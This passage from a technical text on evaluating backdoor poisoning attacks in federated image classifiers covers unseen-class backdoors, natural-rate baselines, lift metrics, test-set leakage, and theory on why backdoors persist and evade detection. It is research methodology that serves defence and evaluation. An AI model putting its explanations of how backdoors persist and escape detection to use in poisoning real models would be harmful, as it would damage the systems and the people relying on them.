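A test with a held-out class is meaningless if the model has trained on that class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector of unfamiliar documents that scored an AUC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, which the model had seen in training, so the detector's correct judgments that they were familiar counted as errors. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUC rose to 0.911. Ignoring the "dog" label of a finished ten-class model would be the same mistake, because the model would still have learned from dogs.

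Pretraining can cause the same problem less visibly. Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. If $Y_p$ is the set of classes in that earlier training and $Y_u$ the set of unseen classes, *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) requires that

$$Y_p \cap Y_u = \emptyset$$

Researchers have often broken this rule. *Zero-Shot Learning* found that six of the ten "unseen" classes in one standard animal test, including leopards and pigs, were among the thousand ImageNet classes used for pretraining. One leading method's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.0% on a new split that avoided the overlap. The new split also changed which animals were tested, so the overlap may not explain the whole fall, but every method had been more accurate on the overlapping classes.

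ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network pretrained on it is unsuitable for a test in which dogs are the unseen class. The direction of the error is hard to predict, because the dog features learned in pretraining might help the model separate dogs from cats, which would lower the natural rate, or might give the attacker a ready-made feature to attach to the "cat" label. Models pretrained on huge collections of captioned web images are even less suitable, because their training data probably includes most everyday objects. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) suggests testing such models on specialised images instead, such as pathology slides or satellite photographs.

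Near-duplicate images make it hard to tell learning from memorising. Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images also appear elsewhere in the data, sometimes shifted or recoloured. A network with a 5.3% error rate on the whole CIFAR-10 test set made no errors on the images with a duplicate in the training set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applied a stricter standard and put the CIFAR-10 figure at about 8%.

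Let $L$ be the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the attacker's training data. The measured attack accuracy $A$ is then a mixture:

$$A = (1 - L)\,A_{\text{new}} + L\,A_{\text{dup}}$$

Here $A_{\text{new}}$ is the accuracy on new images and $A_{\text{dup}}$ the accuracy on near-duplicates. In the worst case, the model gives every duplicate the target label, so $A_{\text{dup}} = 1$. Barz and Denzler counted 19 duplicates among the dogs, so $L$ is at most 1.9%. A measured accuracy of 80% would then mean at least 79.6% on new dogs, a negligible difference. Camels are not among the 14 worst CIFAR-100 classes, so at most 17 of their 100 test images have duplicates, and a measured 80% could mean as little as 76% on new camels.

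Near-duplicates are much more common in some other collections. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that 28.8% of the test images in one public set of brain scans, and 65.7% in another, had near-duplicates in the training set, though it found none in a set of chest X-rays. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, a random split would have given 75% of the test images a near-duplicate in training. With that much duplication, a model could score 80% on the test while classifying only 20% of new images correctly.

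The remedy is to split the data by group. *E-Waste-Bench* computes a 64-bit fingerprint for each image, designed so that similar images get similar fingerprints. It groups images whose fingerprints differ from a central image's by at most six bits, and puts each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For CIFAR, Barz and Denzler published the ciFAIR test sets, which replace the duplicates with new images.

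Imported datasets also need to be checked for images of known classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses versions of the standard far-OOD datasets for CIFAR from which the curators had removed 1,305 images that overlapped with known categories. CIFAR-10 has a class for cars, so a street scene containing a car does not belong in an unseen-class test of a CIFAR-10 model.

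Even a clean test can mislead if it covers only one convenient pair of classes. When Balachandran repeated the corrected document test with three other withheld classes, the scores ranged from 0.818 to 0.891. Abad and colleagues report that researchers tested over 73% of the defences in their review on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the dataset is often a convenient choice too. Testing four withheld classes with three targets each and five seeds would take 60 attacked runs per defence. The unattacked runs without a defence add only 20, since each serves all three targets.

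## Measuring attack accuracy

When the runs have finished, the evaluator has a list of predicted labels and must turn it into a score. The usual score is attack accuracy, the share of the attacked test inputs that the model gives the target label. For a model $f$, a target label $t$ and attacked test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula is the same for every kind of backdoor, but the inputs that make up the denominator $n$ differ.

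| Backdoor | Inputs in the denominator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, with a trigger | Test images from every class except the target, with the trigger added | 9,000 CIFAR-10 images with a sticker |
| In-distribution, no trigger | All test images of the attacked class | 1,000 dogs |
| Edge-case | Test images of the rare kind | Southwest planes |
| Out-of-distribution | Test images of the unseen class | 1,000 dogs, or 100 camels |

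The exclusion in the first row keeps correct classifications from counting as successful attacks. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, leaves out test items that already carry the target label. Abad and colleagues use a looser definition, which divides by all inputs with a trigger. Under that definition, if the target is "truck" and there are ten balanced classes, a model with no backdoor that recognises 95% of trucks would score at least 9.5%.

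In dogs-to-trucks, a share $A$ of attacked images gets the target label, a share $R$ gets the correct label and a share $E$ gets some other wrong label, so $A + R + E = 1$. In dogs-to-cats, no label is correct, so $A + E = 1$. A perfect defence therefore restores the correct answers in dogs-to-trucks, but in dogs-to-cats it can only restore the wrong answers that a model trained without the backdoor would give, and many of those will also be "cat".

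### Why benign accuracy misses the attack

Suppose the attacked class makes up a share $s$ of the benign test set and the attack lowers accuracy on that class from $R_0$ to $R_1$. If nothing else changes, benign accuracy falls by

$$s\,(R_0 - R_1)$$

When only one class is affected, overall accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points with ten balanced classes and one point with a hundred. The real fall is smaller because no model recognises every dog to begin with. If accuracy on dogs went from 88% to 4%, a ten-class model would lose 8.4 points of overall accuracy.

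A one-point drop in overall accuracy is easy to miss. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost half a point, and accuracy in federated learning also varies slightly between rounds. Measuring accuracy for each class still reveals the attack, because accuracy on the attacked class falls from perhaps 70% to nearly zero.

The benign test set omits unseen classes, so $s$ is zero for them. Xu and colleagues tested an attack with four malicious clients out of 20 and a server that used plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, benign accuracy was 91.80% with the attack and 91.93% without it, and attack accuracy was 99.03%. On CIFAR-100, benign accuracy was 71.13% with the attack and 71.12% without it, and attack accuracy was 97.63%.

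Xu and colleagues count this preserved accuracy as a sign of stealth. It makes the attack hard to notice, but it is little evidence of how skilfully the attacker built the backdoor. Benign accuracy is still worth reporting, since false labels on dogs could make the model worse at recognising real cats, and a defence can also harm the model. In the review by Abad and colleagues, papers reported attack success rates for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences, but benign accuracy for only about 48% and 39%.

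### Subtracting what an honest model does

The natural rate $N$ comes from the same formula and the same test images, with an unattacked model $f_0$ in place of $f$:

$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_0(x_i) = t]$$

Lift is the difference between the two rates, and normalised lift divides that difference by the largest value it could take:

$$L = A - N \qquad\qquad L^{*} = \frac{A - N}{1 - N}$$

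Suppose an unattacked model labels 60 of 100 dogs as cats, and the attacked model labels 90 as cats. The lift is 30 points, meaning 30 extra errors per hundred inputs. The attack could have added at most 40 errors, so the normalised lift is 30/40, or 75%. Normalised lift measures the attacker's net gain as a share of the possible gain, so it is better for comparing target labels that the unattacked model uses at different rates. Both measures are negative if the attacked model uses the target label less often than the unattacked one.

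Raw attack accuracy still belongs in the results, because a model that labels two thirds of dogs as cats is unreliable on dogs whether or not an attacker caused the errors.

Researchers who study triggers have made similar comparisons. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports an "ASR-Baseline", the rate at which a clean model gives the target label to images with the trigger. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) runs the same altered test images through a backdoored model and a matching clean one, and treats the difference between their results as the backdoor's effect.

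Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, faced the same problem in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. They tested whether a model that had supposedly forgotten a class could quickly relearn it. A model that had never seen the class might also learn it quickly if its general features were good enough, so they retrained a matched model without the class and reported how far the unlearned model's score exceeded the retrained model's.

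### The natural rate for dogs labelled as cats

Neves does not report a natural rate for dogs-to-cats, but two failed attacks give a good idea of it. In these runs the server used FreqFed, a defence that filters client updates. The attackers used 3DFed and Neurotoxin, two existing methods for planting backdoors in federated learning.

| Attack method and task | Highest attack accuracy | 100 rounds after the attack | 300 rounds after | 600 rounds after |
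|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DFed, dogs to trucks | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neurotoxin, dogs to trucks | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3DFed, dogs to cats | 76.0% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| Neurotoxin, dogs to cats | 80.5% | 64.9% | 66.5% | 65.4% |

According to Neves, FreqFed removed all of Neurotoxin's malicious updates in both of these tasks, and 3DFed's attempts failed throughout the attack period. These failed attacks scored almost zero on the known class but about two thirds on the unseen class.

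The most likely explanation, inferred from the table rather than measured, is that an unattacked model labels about 66% of dogs as cats. This fits Neves's remark that the model assigns dogs to the attacker's target "with considerable probability", which Neves takes as a sign that such behaviour may be inherently hard to prevent. The scores also stayed level for 500 rounds of honest training.

The estimate could be off by several points. FreqFed also discarded many honest updates during the attack, so a model trained without the defence might have a different natural rate. Some of 3DFed's influence may also have survived. The figure is slightly higher under a second defence, FLShield. Model replacement, an attack that Neves judged ineffective there for all three kinds of backdoor, left scores between 68.5% and 70.1%.

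Neves's own attack, with one malicious client per round and no defence, still scored 87.0% on dogs-to-cats 600 rounds after it stopped. Assuming a natural rate of 66%, the lift is 21 points and the normalised lift is 21/34, or 62%. A natural rate of 60% would give 27 points and 68%, and a rate of 70% would give 17 points and 57%. The attack had a clear effect under all three assumptions, but the model would probably have labelled most of those dogs as cats anyway.

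On the digits that Xu and colleagues used, attack accuracy was 99.03% under plain averaging and 5.86% when the server removed every malicious update. The lift is 93.2 points and the normalised lift is 99%, so the attack accounts for almost the whole score. The raw scores of 87% and 99% are only 12 points apart, but the lifts differ by 72 points.

### Where unattacked models send a missing class

Studies of machine unlearning measure natural rates directly. To judge whether a model has forgotten a class, researchers compare it with one retrained from scratch without that class. The retrained model is also the control needed to test an unseen-class backdoor, except that these studies train a single network on pooled data instead of using federated learning.

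Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 without trucks and then showed it trucks. It labelled 69.32% of them as automobiles, 13.47% as airplanes and 12.60% as ships. The other six labels shared the remaining 4.61%. If an attacker then reached an attack accuracy of 90% with trucks, its meaning would depend heavily on the target label:

| Target label for trucks | Natural rate | Lift at 90% | Normalised lift at 90% |
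|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 69.3% | 20.7 points | 67% |
| Airplane | 13.5% | 76.5 points | 88% |
| Ship | 12.6% | 77.4 points | 89% |
| Any of the other six | At most 4.6% | At least 85.4 points | At least 90% |

The figure for automobiles is close to the estimate for dogs labelled as cats. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) reports the reverse case, in which a network retrained without cats labelled many of them as dogs.

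In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) retrained networks with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes left out in turn and found that the networks assigned images of the missing class mostly to a few similar labels. They also trained a small classifier to decide whether an image belongs to a label, using only the network's score for that label. When the networks had been trained without automobiles, the "truck" classifier accepted 90.1% of automobile images, and when they had been trained without beavers, the "shrew" classifier accepted 74.9% of beaver images.

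Across three retrained networks, these two percentages had standard deviations of only 1.0 and 1.6 points, which suggests that the pull of a near class towards its closest label varies little between training runs. The percentages are not natural rates, because the classifiers for several labels could accept the same image.

Retraining is expensive, and an evaluator might hope to avoid it by taking a model trained on all ten classes, deleting the probability of the class $z$ that is supposed to be unseen, and scaling up the others:

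$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(z \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \neq z$$

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared this estimate with results from retrained networks. The network retrained without automobiles leaned much more strongly towards "truck" than the rescaled probabilities implied. The estimate would therefore tend to understate the natural rate of a near target and overstate the attacker's lift.

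Far classes behave less predictably. Xu and colleagues describe the ideal result of a defence as "random guesses" on unseen inputs, which would mean a natural rate of 10% for every CIFAR-10 label. But the natural rates only have to add up to 100% across all the labels:

$$\sum_{t} N_t = 1$$

With ten labels, the natural rate always averages 10% across the labels, but the rate for any one label can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) describes a ten-label CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all images of random noise as birds. An attacker who chose noise as the unseen class and "bird" as the target would score close to 100% even without a backdoor, whereas the natural rate for "ship" would be close to zero.

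*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a possible reason. As inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a fixed value, close to the best prediction possible without using the input. When the classes are balanced, this prediction gives each class roughly equal probability. One label usually still has a slightly higher probability than the rest, and if it is the same label for every noise image, the network will assign that label to all of them.

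The number of labels also affects the natural rate. In *What do CNN neurons learn*, a network with only the labels "cat" and "dog" classified 72.5% of horses as dogs, and most images from every other unseen class as cats. With two labels, at least one must have a natural rate of 50% or more for any class, however little the class resembles that label. A high attack accuracy on a classifier with few labels is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with the control run.

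### The trouble with maximum scores

Neves tabulates the highest attack accuracy each attack reached, reasoning that the attacker is trying to raise it as training goes on. Because accuracy fluctuates from round to round, the maximum comes from the round in which chance favoured the attacker most.

Suppose the share of dogs labelled as cats varies around 66% with a standard deviation of five points, and the attacker has no influence. If the rounds were independent, the highest of 300 values would average roughly 80%, about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. This is only a rough guide, because successive rounds are not independent and the five points are an assumption. Still, the failed Neurotoxin attack peaked at 80.5% before the scores settled around 66%.

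The same fluctuation adds almost nothing to the score for a known class. Honest clients keep teaching the model what dogs look like, so it rarely comes close to labeling a dog "truck". Neurotoxin's highest score on dogs-to-trucks was 0.2%. Comparing maximum scores therefore makes unseen-class backdoors look stronger than in-distribution backdoors even when both have failed.

A defence can make the fluctuation worse. Under FLShield, model replacement reached a maximum of 87.1% on dogs-to-cats, although Neves reports that the attack did not work. Neves explains that FLShield sometimes discarded many updates in one round, which caused occasional spikes. The 87.1% would be a lift of about 18 points over the roughly 69% at which the scores later settled, but none of that lift shows that the attacker planted a backdoor.

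If an evaluator does use a maximum, the control needs one as well, over the same rounds:

$$L_{\max} = \max_{r} A_r - \max_{r} N_r$$

Here $A_r$ and $N_r$ are the attack accuracy and the natural rate after round $r$. FLShield has no such control, but the failed attack can serve as a substitute. Neves's own attack reached a maximum of 93.2% under that defence, about 6 points above the failed attack's 87.1%. Six hundred rounds after the attacks stopped, the two scores were 83.4% and 68.6%, a gap of about 15 points. The second comparison is more informative because the maximum scores are both close to 100% and have less room to differ.

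A report should also state which rounds each accuracy figure covers. For dogs-to-cats with one malicious client per round and no defence, Neves reports a maximum of 94.7%, but the average 100 rounds after the attack is 96.3%. Neves describes the maximum as the highest value observed during the experiment, and an average cannot exceed the highest value it includes. The maximum therefore probably covers only the attacked rounds, unless one of the numbers is a misprint.

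A safer method is to choose the rounds before looking at any results, for example the last 20 attacked rounds, and to average each model's attack accuracy over them.

### Uncertainty on small test sets

The attacked model and the control see the same images, which allows a more precise comparison than two separate percentages. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the attacked model gives the target label, and $c$ the number that only the control does. Then

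$$L = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(L) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the control labels 660 of 1,000 dogs as cats and the attacked model labels 870 of them as cats, with $b = 240$ and $c = 30$. The lift is 21 points with a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 18 to 24 points. With the same proportions and 100 images, the interval is about 12 to 30 points.

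Normalised lift is less precise when the natural rate is high, because dividing by $1 - N$ magnifies errors. A five-point error in attack accuracy becomes an error of about 15 points in normalised lift at a natural rate of 66%, but remains about five points at a natural rate of 6%.

Scores close to 0 or 100% need a different interval. In Neves's tests, the camels-to-clouds backdoor reached 98%. If that means 98 of the 100 camels in the CIFAR-100 test set, the usual standard error gives a range from 95.3% to 100.7%, which is impossible at the top. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

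$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the attack succeeds on 98 of 100 camel images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 93.0% to 99.5%. This interval does not account for 98% being the highest accuracy over many rounds.

Even if none of $n$ images gets the target label, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 0.00% for MNIST digits on CIFAR-100 after perfect removal of the malicious updates. If they used all 10,000 MNIST test images, the true rate for that model was at most about 0.03%. With only 100 camel images, a score of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

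All these intervals describe one pair of trained models. They measure how much the result might change with new photographs, but not with a new training run, which can change it much more. With perfect removal of malicious updates, Xu and colleagues found a rate of 5.86% for digits on CIFAR-10 when 16 honest clients remained and 10.42% when 11 remained. With 10,000 digits, the standard error of each figure is at most about 0.3 points, so the choice of test images cannot explain the gap. The two rates came from different models, trained by different sets of honest clients on different data.

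Another of their results shows how this can mislead. In a test with 100 clients and evenly divided data, the attack accuracy was 10.18% with perfect removal and 8.30% with Multi-Krum, which let through 1.86% of the malicious updates. Because Multi-Krum cannot remove more malicious updates than perfect removal does, the negative lift of about two points more likely reflects ordinary variation between two trained models, and a positive lift of two points in such a test would be no more meaningful.

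To include this variation, the evaluator can compute the lift separately for each random seed, using a control run with the same seed, and calculate the interval from those lifts. Suppose five seeds give lifts of 15, 18, 21, 24 and 27 points. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 4.7. For five values, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus $2.78 \times 4.7/\sqrt{5}$, or about 15 to 27 points. This interval is twice as wide as the one from a single pair of models tested on 1,000 dog photographs, and adding more photographs would do little to narrow it.

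## Why backdoors on unseen classes take hold and last

When an attacker labels dogs as trucks, honest clients that have photographs of dogs train on the correct label, so their updates push the shared model away from the false one. If dogs are an unseen class, no honest client has such photographs, so nothing in the honest data contradicts the false label.

Neves saw the effect of this correction when testing an attacker who controlled one client in 1,000. Attack accuracy rose a little each time the malicious client took part and fell while only honest clients trained, with larger falls for dogs-to-trucks than for the edge-case and unseen-class backdoors. Even so, after the malicious client had taken part about 15 times in 1,000 rounds, attack accuracy was between 79% and 97% for all three backdoors, so correction by honest clients slows an in-distribution backdoor but may not prevent it.

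Honest clients can also weaken a backdoor on a class they have never seen, because all classes share the same weights. A very small classifier shows both effects.

### An example with two features

Suppose each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The classifier answers "plus" if the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and "minus" if it is negative. Honest clients hold the points (1, 0), labelled plus, and (−1, 0), labelled minus. The unseen class is the point (−1, 1), which the attacker wants the model to label plus.

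| Point | Who holds it | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Honest clients | 1, plus | 1, plus |
| (−1, 0) | Honest clients | −1, minus | −1, minus |
| (−1, 1) | Attacker only | −1, minus | 1, plus |

Both sets of weights classify the honest points correctly, so testing on honest data cannot distinguish them. The attacker needs $w_2$ to be larger than $w_1$, and the honest points don't constrain $w_2$ because their second feature is zero.

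An in-distribution attacker would want the model to label (−1, 0) itself as plus. That requires a negative $w_1$, but the honest label requires a positive one. No weights can satisfy both, so the attacker has to keep outweighing the honest clients for the backdoor to last.

Suppose the attacker leaves when the weights are (1, 2), and honest clients continue training with gradient descent on the logistic loss. Each honest point changes a weight in proportion to the matching feature. The second feature is zero on honest points, so $w_2$ stays at 2. But $w_1$ keeps growing, because the logistic loss continues to fall as correct scores move further from zero. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ passes 2 after about 57 steps, and the model classifies the unseen point as minus again. If the attacker had left $w_2$ at 5, this would take about 1,500 steps. An in-distribution backdoor with $w_1 = -1$ would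 be gone after 17 steps.

The unseen-class backdoor therefore fades even though no honest client corrects it. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would make it fade faster, since no example from an honest client increases $w_2$ again.

### Room for an extra rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a general measure of the freedom that $w_2$ provides here. They consider problems with two labels, −1 and +1. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of honest inputs, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers the learner can choose from, and $h^*$ the true classifier, which belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. The learner can memorise $k$ irrelevant sets on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat{h} \in \mathcal{H}$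 satisfies

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1.$$

The *memorisation capacity* is the largest such $k$. In the two-feature example it is at least one, because the two sets of weights in the table agree on the honest points but give (−1, 1) different labels. If a linear classifier has $d$ features and the honest data span only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. The capacity is zero when the honest data fill a whole convex region around the origin and the classifier's boundary must be straight and pass through the origin, because any movement of the boundary then changes the labels of some honest points.

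The attacker in this framework takes examples that do not have the target label, applies a "patch function" that adds a trigger without changing the true label, and puts them in the training set under the target label. The learner then picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about this attack:

- If the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the allowed patches can produce, then some patch gives the attacker a working backdoor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model assigns the target label to at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new patched inputs. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of $\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)\right)/\varepsilon$, where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is a standard measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is.
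- If that capacity is zero, no attack can meet the framework's conditions for success.

The number of poisoned examples in the first theorem does not depend on how much clean data the learner has, so they can be a tiny share of the total. The second theorem requires, among other conditions, that some classifier fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error. It therefore does not cover an attacker who accepts some errors on clean examples, as in the dogs-to-trucks case.

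The definition applies to unseen classes, but the theorems apply only by analogy. An "irrelevant set" can be any set of inputs that honest data never produce, including photographs of dogs. The theorems, however, are about patched examples that have a true label, such as (−1, 1) when it is understood as the minus point (−1, 0) with the trigger (0, 1) added. Inputs from an unseen class have no true label. The theorems also assume two labels and a learner that picks the best classifier on pooled data, whereas image classifiers usually have more labels and federated averaging runs over many rounds. Nor do the theorems cover persistence. Once the attacker leaves, the clean and backdoored classifiers fit the honest data equally well, and nothing in the framework determines which one further training will produce.

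Experiments on neural networks support the general idea that spare capacity helps a backdoor take hold. Wang and colleagues planted the same edge-case backdoor in networks of different sizes. It was harder to insert in an image classifier when the layers were half as wide. In a text classifier, it was easy to insert when the internal representation had 100 or more dimensions, and less easy below that. Shrinking a model as a defence has a drawback, because the smaller networks were also worse at their main task.

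### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also proved a result about how far a trained network has to change to hold a backdoor. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make an unchanged model give a wrong answer. Take a fully connected network of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), with weight matrices of norm at most one. Suppose that each of $k$ attacked inputs has an alteration smaller than $\varepsilon$ that produces the target label. Then changing a single layer from $W$ to some $W'$ produces the target label on the *unaltered* inputs and preserves the output on every honest training example, with

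$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \leq \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs for all the examples. For $k = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 5$, the bound is 0.2.

The main condition is that these rows are linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that means a width of at least 50,000. The theorem also covers only the particular images in the set. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that an attacker's training would find them. Within those limits, it holds for unseen classes too, because the proof doesn't depend on how probable the inputs are.

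The proof gives a lower bound as well. If $a$ and $a'$ are the layer's inputs for an attacked and an honest example, and $e$ is the change that the adversarial alteration makes to $a$, then

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \geq \frac{\lVert We \rVert}{\lVert a - a' \rVert}.$$

This kind of backdoor therefore requires a large change if the attacked input is hard to push towards the target label and lies close to an honest example that must keep its own label. Wang and colleagues take this as an indirect argument for attacking rare inputs, which lie further from honest examples.

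Two further results concern detection. The first is that deciding whether a ReLU network agrees with a reference function on every input in $[0,1]^n$ is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case. This result applies to the worst case and to exact agreement on all inputs. Testing only what the model does with dogs is much easier, though an unseen class has no correct reference answer to compare with.

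The second result assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over $[0,1]^n$. Wang and colleagues show that two networks can then differ only in a region so small that gradient-based methods will almost certainly miss it. Suppose, for example, that the networks differ only when the average input value exceeds 0.75. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and the probability that uniform random values average that much is below $e^{-384}$. If the networks are flat outside the region, their gradients there can't be used to locate it. Real photographs are not uniform noise, however, and a tester who already suspects dogs can show the model photographs of dogs. The result is therefore discouraging mainly for testers who don't have a suspected class.

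### Which honest images erase a backdoor

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested the correction argument by changing the data honest clients held after an attack. Their backdoor made a CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of vertically striped walls as birds. The attacker replaced the whole shared model with a malicious one at round 3,000, and only honest clients trained after that.

The backdoor lasted much longer when Dai and Li removed the other cars from the honest data, and faded sooner when they removed the birds. Removing any other class made very little difference. Dai and Li call the cars "interferers" because the cars look like the poisoned images but carry a different label. They call the birds "facilitators" because the birds share the target label and help keep the backdoor in the model.

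An unseen class has no interferers in this sense, but it still has facilitators. In the dogs-to-cats example, honest clients have no dogs but plenty of cats. The experiment doesn't match this case exactly, because the car model had trained on cars for 3,000 rounds before the attack and still had a "car" label.

Dai and Li's result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the backdoor weakened when honest clients also held correctly labelled edge cases. Wang and colleagues believe that the honest clients' training on those examples erases the backdoor.

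### How long Neves's backdoors lasted

Neves measured persistence with one malicious client in every attacked round and no defence.

| Dataset and backdoor | Kind | Maximum | 100 rounds after the attack | 300 rounds after | 600 rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dogs to trucks | In-distribution | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.8% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Southwest planes to trucks | Edge-case | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
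| CIFAR-10, dogs to cats | Out-of-distribution | 94.7% | 96.3% | 92.1% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100, beds to couches | In-distribution | 98.0% | 88.0% | 64.0% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100, camels to clouds | Out-of-distribution | 98.0% | 73.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the in-distribution backdoor faded most, which Neves attributes to conflict with the honest updates. The edge-case backdoor faded least, but that result does not generalise. After 600 rounds, the backdoor on old Swedish sevens stood at 50.8% in a digit classifier and 16.4% in a classifier of letters and digits, and an edge-case backdoor in a text model trained on Reddit posts had disappeared. Honest clients in the two character tasks hold many ordinary sevens, which probably interfere with the backdoor.

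The 87.0% attack accuracy for dogs-to-cats includes a natural rate estimated at about 66%. Accuracy was 30 points above that rate 100 rounds after the attack and 21 points above it at 600 rounds, so the model kept about 69% of the lift. That share would be 74% if the natural rate were 60%, and 65% if it were 70%. Dogs-to-trucks, which has a natural rate near zero, kept 60% of its attack accuracy over the same period. The unseen-class backdoor still did better, but its advantage was much smaller than the gap between the raw scores of 87.0% and 54.7%.

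On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, and the unseen-class backdoor faded faster. Neves attributes this to the difficulty of training a model to label camels as clouds. Three unseen-class backdoors on CIFAR-10 also differed in how long they lasted, and Neves describes ships-to-planes as less demanding than horses-to-cars, so the choice of classes matters. But the difficulty of camels-to-clouds did not keep the attacker from planting the backdoor. It reached the same maximum as beds-to-couches, 98%, and the two separated only after the attack stopped.

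Camels resemble cattle and elephants, which honest clients hold under their own labels. These animals could act as interferers for camels even though no honest client has a camel, much as the growth of $w_1$ weakened the backdoor in the two-feature example. The lower bound from Wang and colleagues also suggests this, since camels lie close to honest examples with other labels and far from the target. Neves did not test this, but an evaluator could record which labels the camels receive as the backdoor fades, or remove cattle and elephants from the honest data and check whether the backdoor lasts longer.

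Similarity between the attacked class and the target could account for the order in both datasets:

| | Attacked class resembles the target | Attacked class does not |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, after 600 rounds | Dogs to cats (unseen), 87.0% | Dogs to trucks (known), 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, after 600 rounds | Beds to couches (known), 56.8% | Camels to clouds (unseen), 37.8% |

The similar pair scored higher each time, whether or not honest clients held the attacked class, so these four results cannot separate the effect of an unseen class from that of a similar target. The reversal on CIFAR-100 is also uncertain. When the attacker controlled a random 1% of clients, the scores after 600 rounds were 32.8% for beds and 34.4% for camels, too close to distinguish with 100 test images each. At 3%, they were 54.0% for beds and 42.2% for camels.

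The natural rate also complicates the comparison between datasets. An unattacked model probably labels hardly any camels as clouds, so almost all of the 37.8% would be due to the backdoor. After 600 rounds, the camel backdoor would then still be causing about 37 extra errors per hundred images, compared with about 21 for dogs-to-cats, even though the camel backdoor has the lowest raw score in the table.

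### Fading, settling and coming back

Research on backdoors with triggers also provides evidence that similarity to the target class makes a backdoor last longer. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional backdoors in federated learning typically decay within 100 to 200 rounds. Its own backdoor, which made the network represent triggered images much like genuine images of the target class, still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a related effect in distillation, where a new model is trained to imitate an old one on clean images. If a backdoor relies on features that also help to identify a class, training on clean images keeps reinforcing it, and removing it tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. A backdoor that labels dogs as cats should be reinforced in the same way, since honest clients keep training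 the model on cat features that dogs share.

A backdoor can also last because honest clients rarely update the weights that hold it. *FedSurrogate* (2026) attributes the persistence of Neurotoxin to this, since the attack concentrates its changes in such weights. These weights correspond to $w_2$ in the two-feature example.

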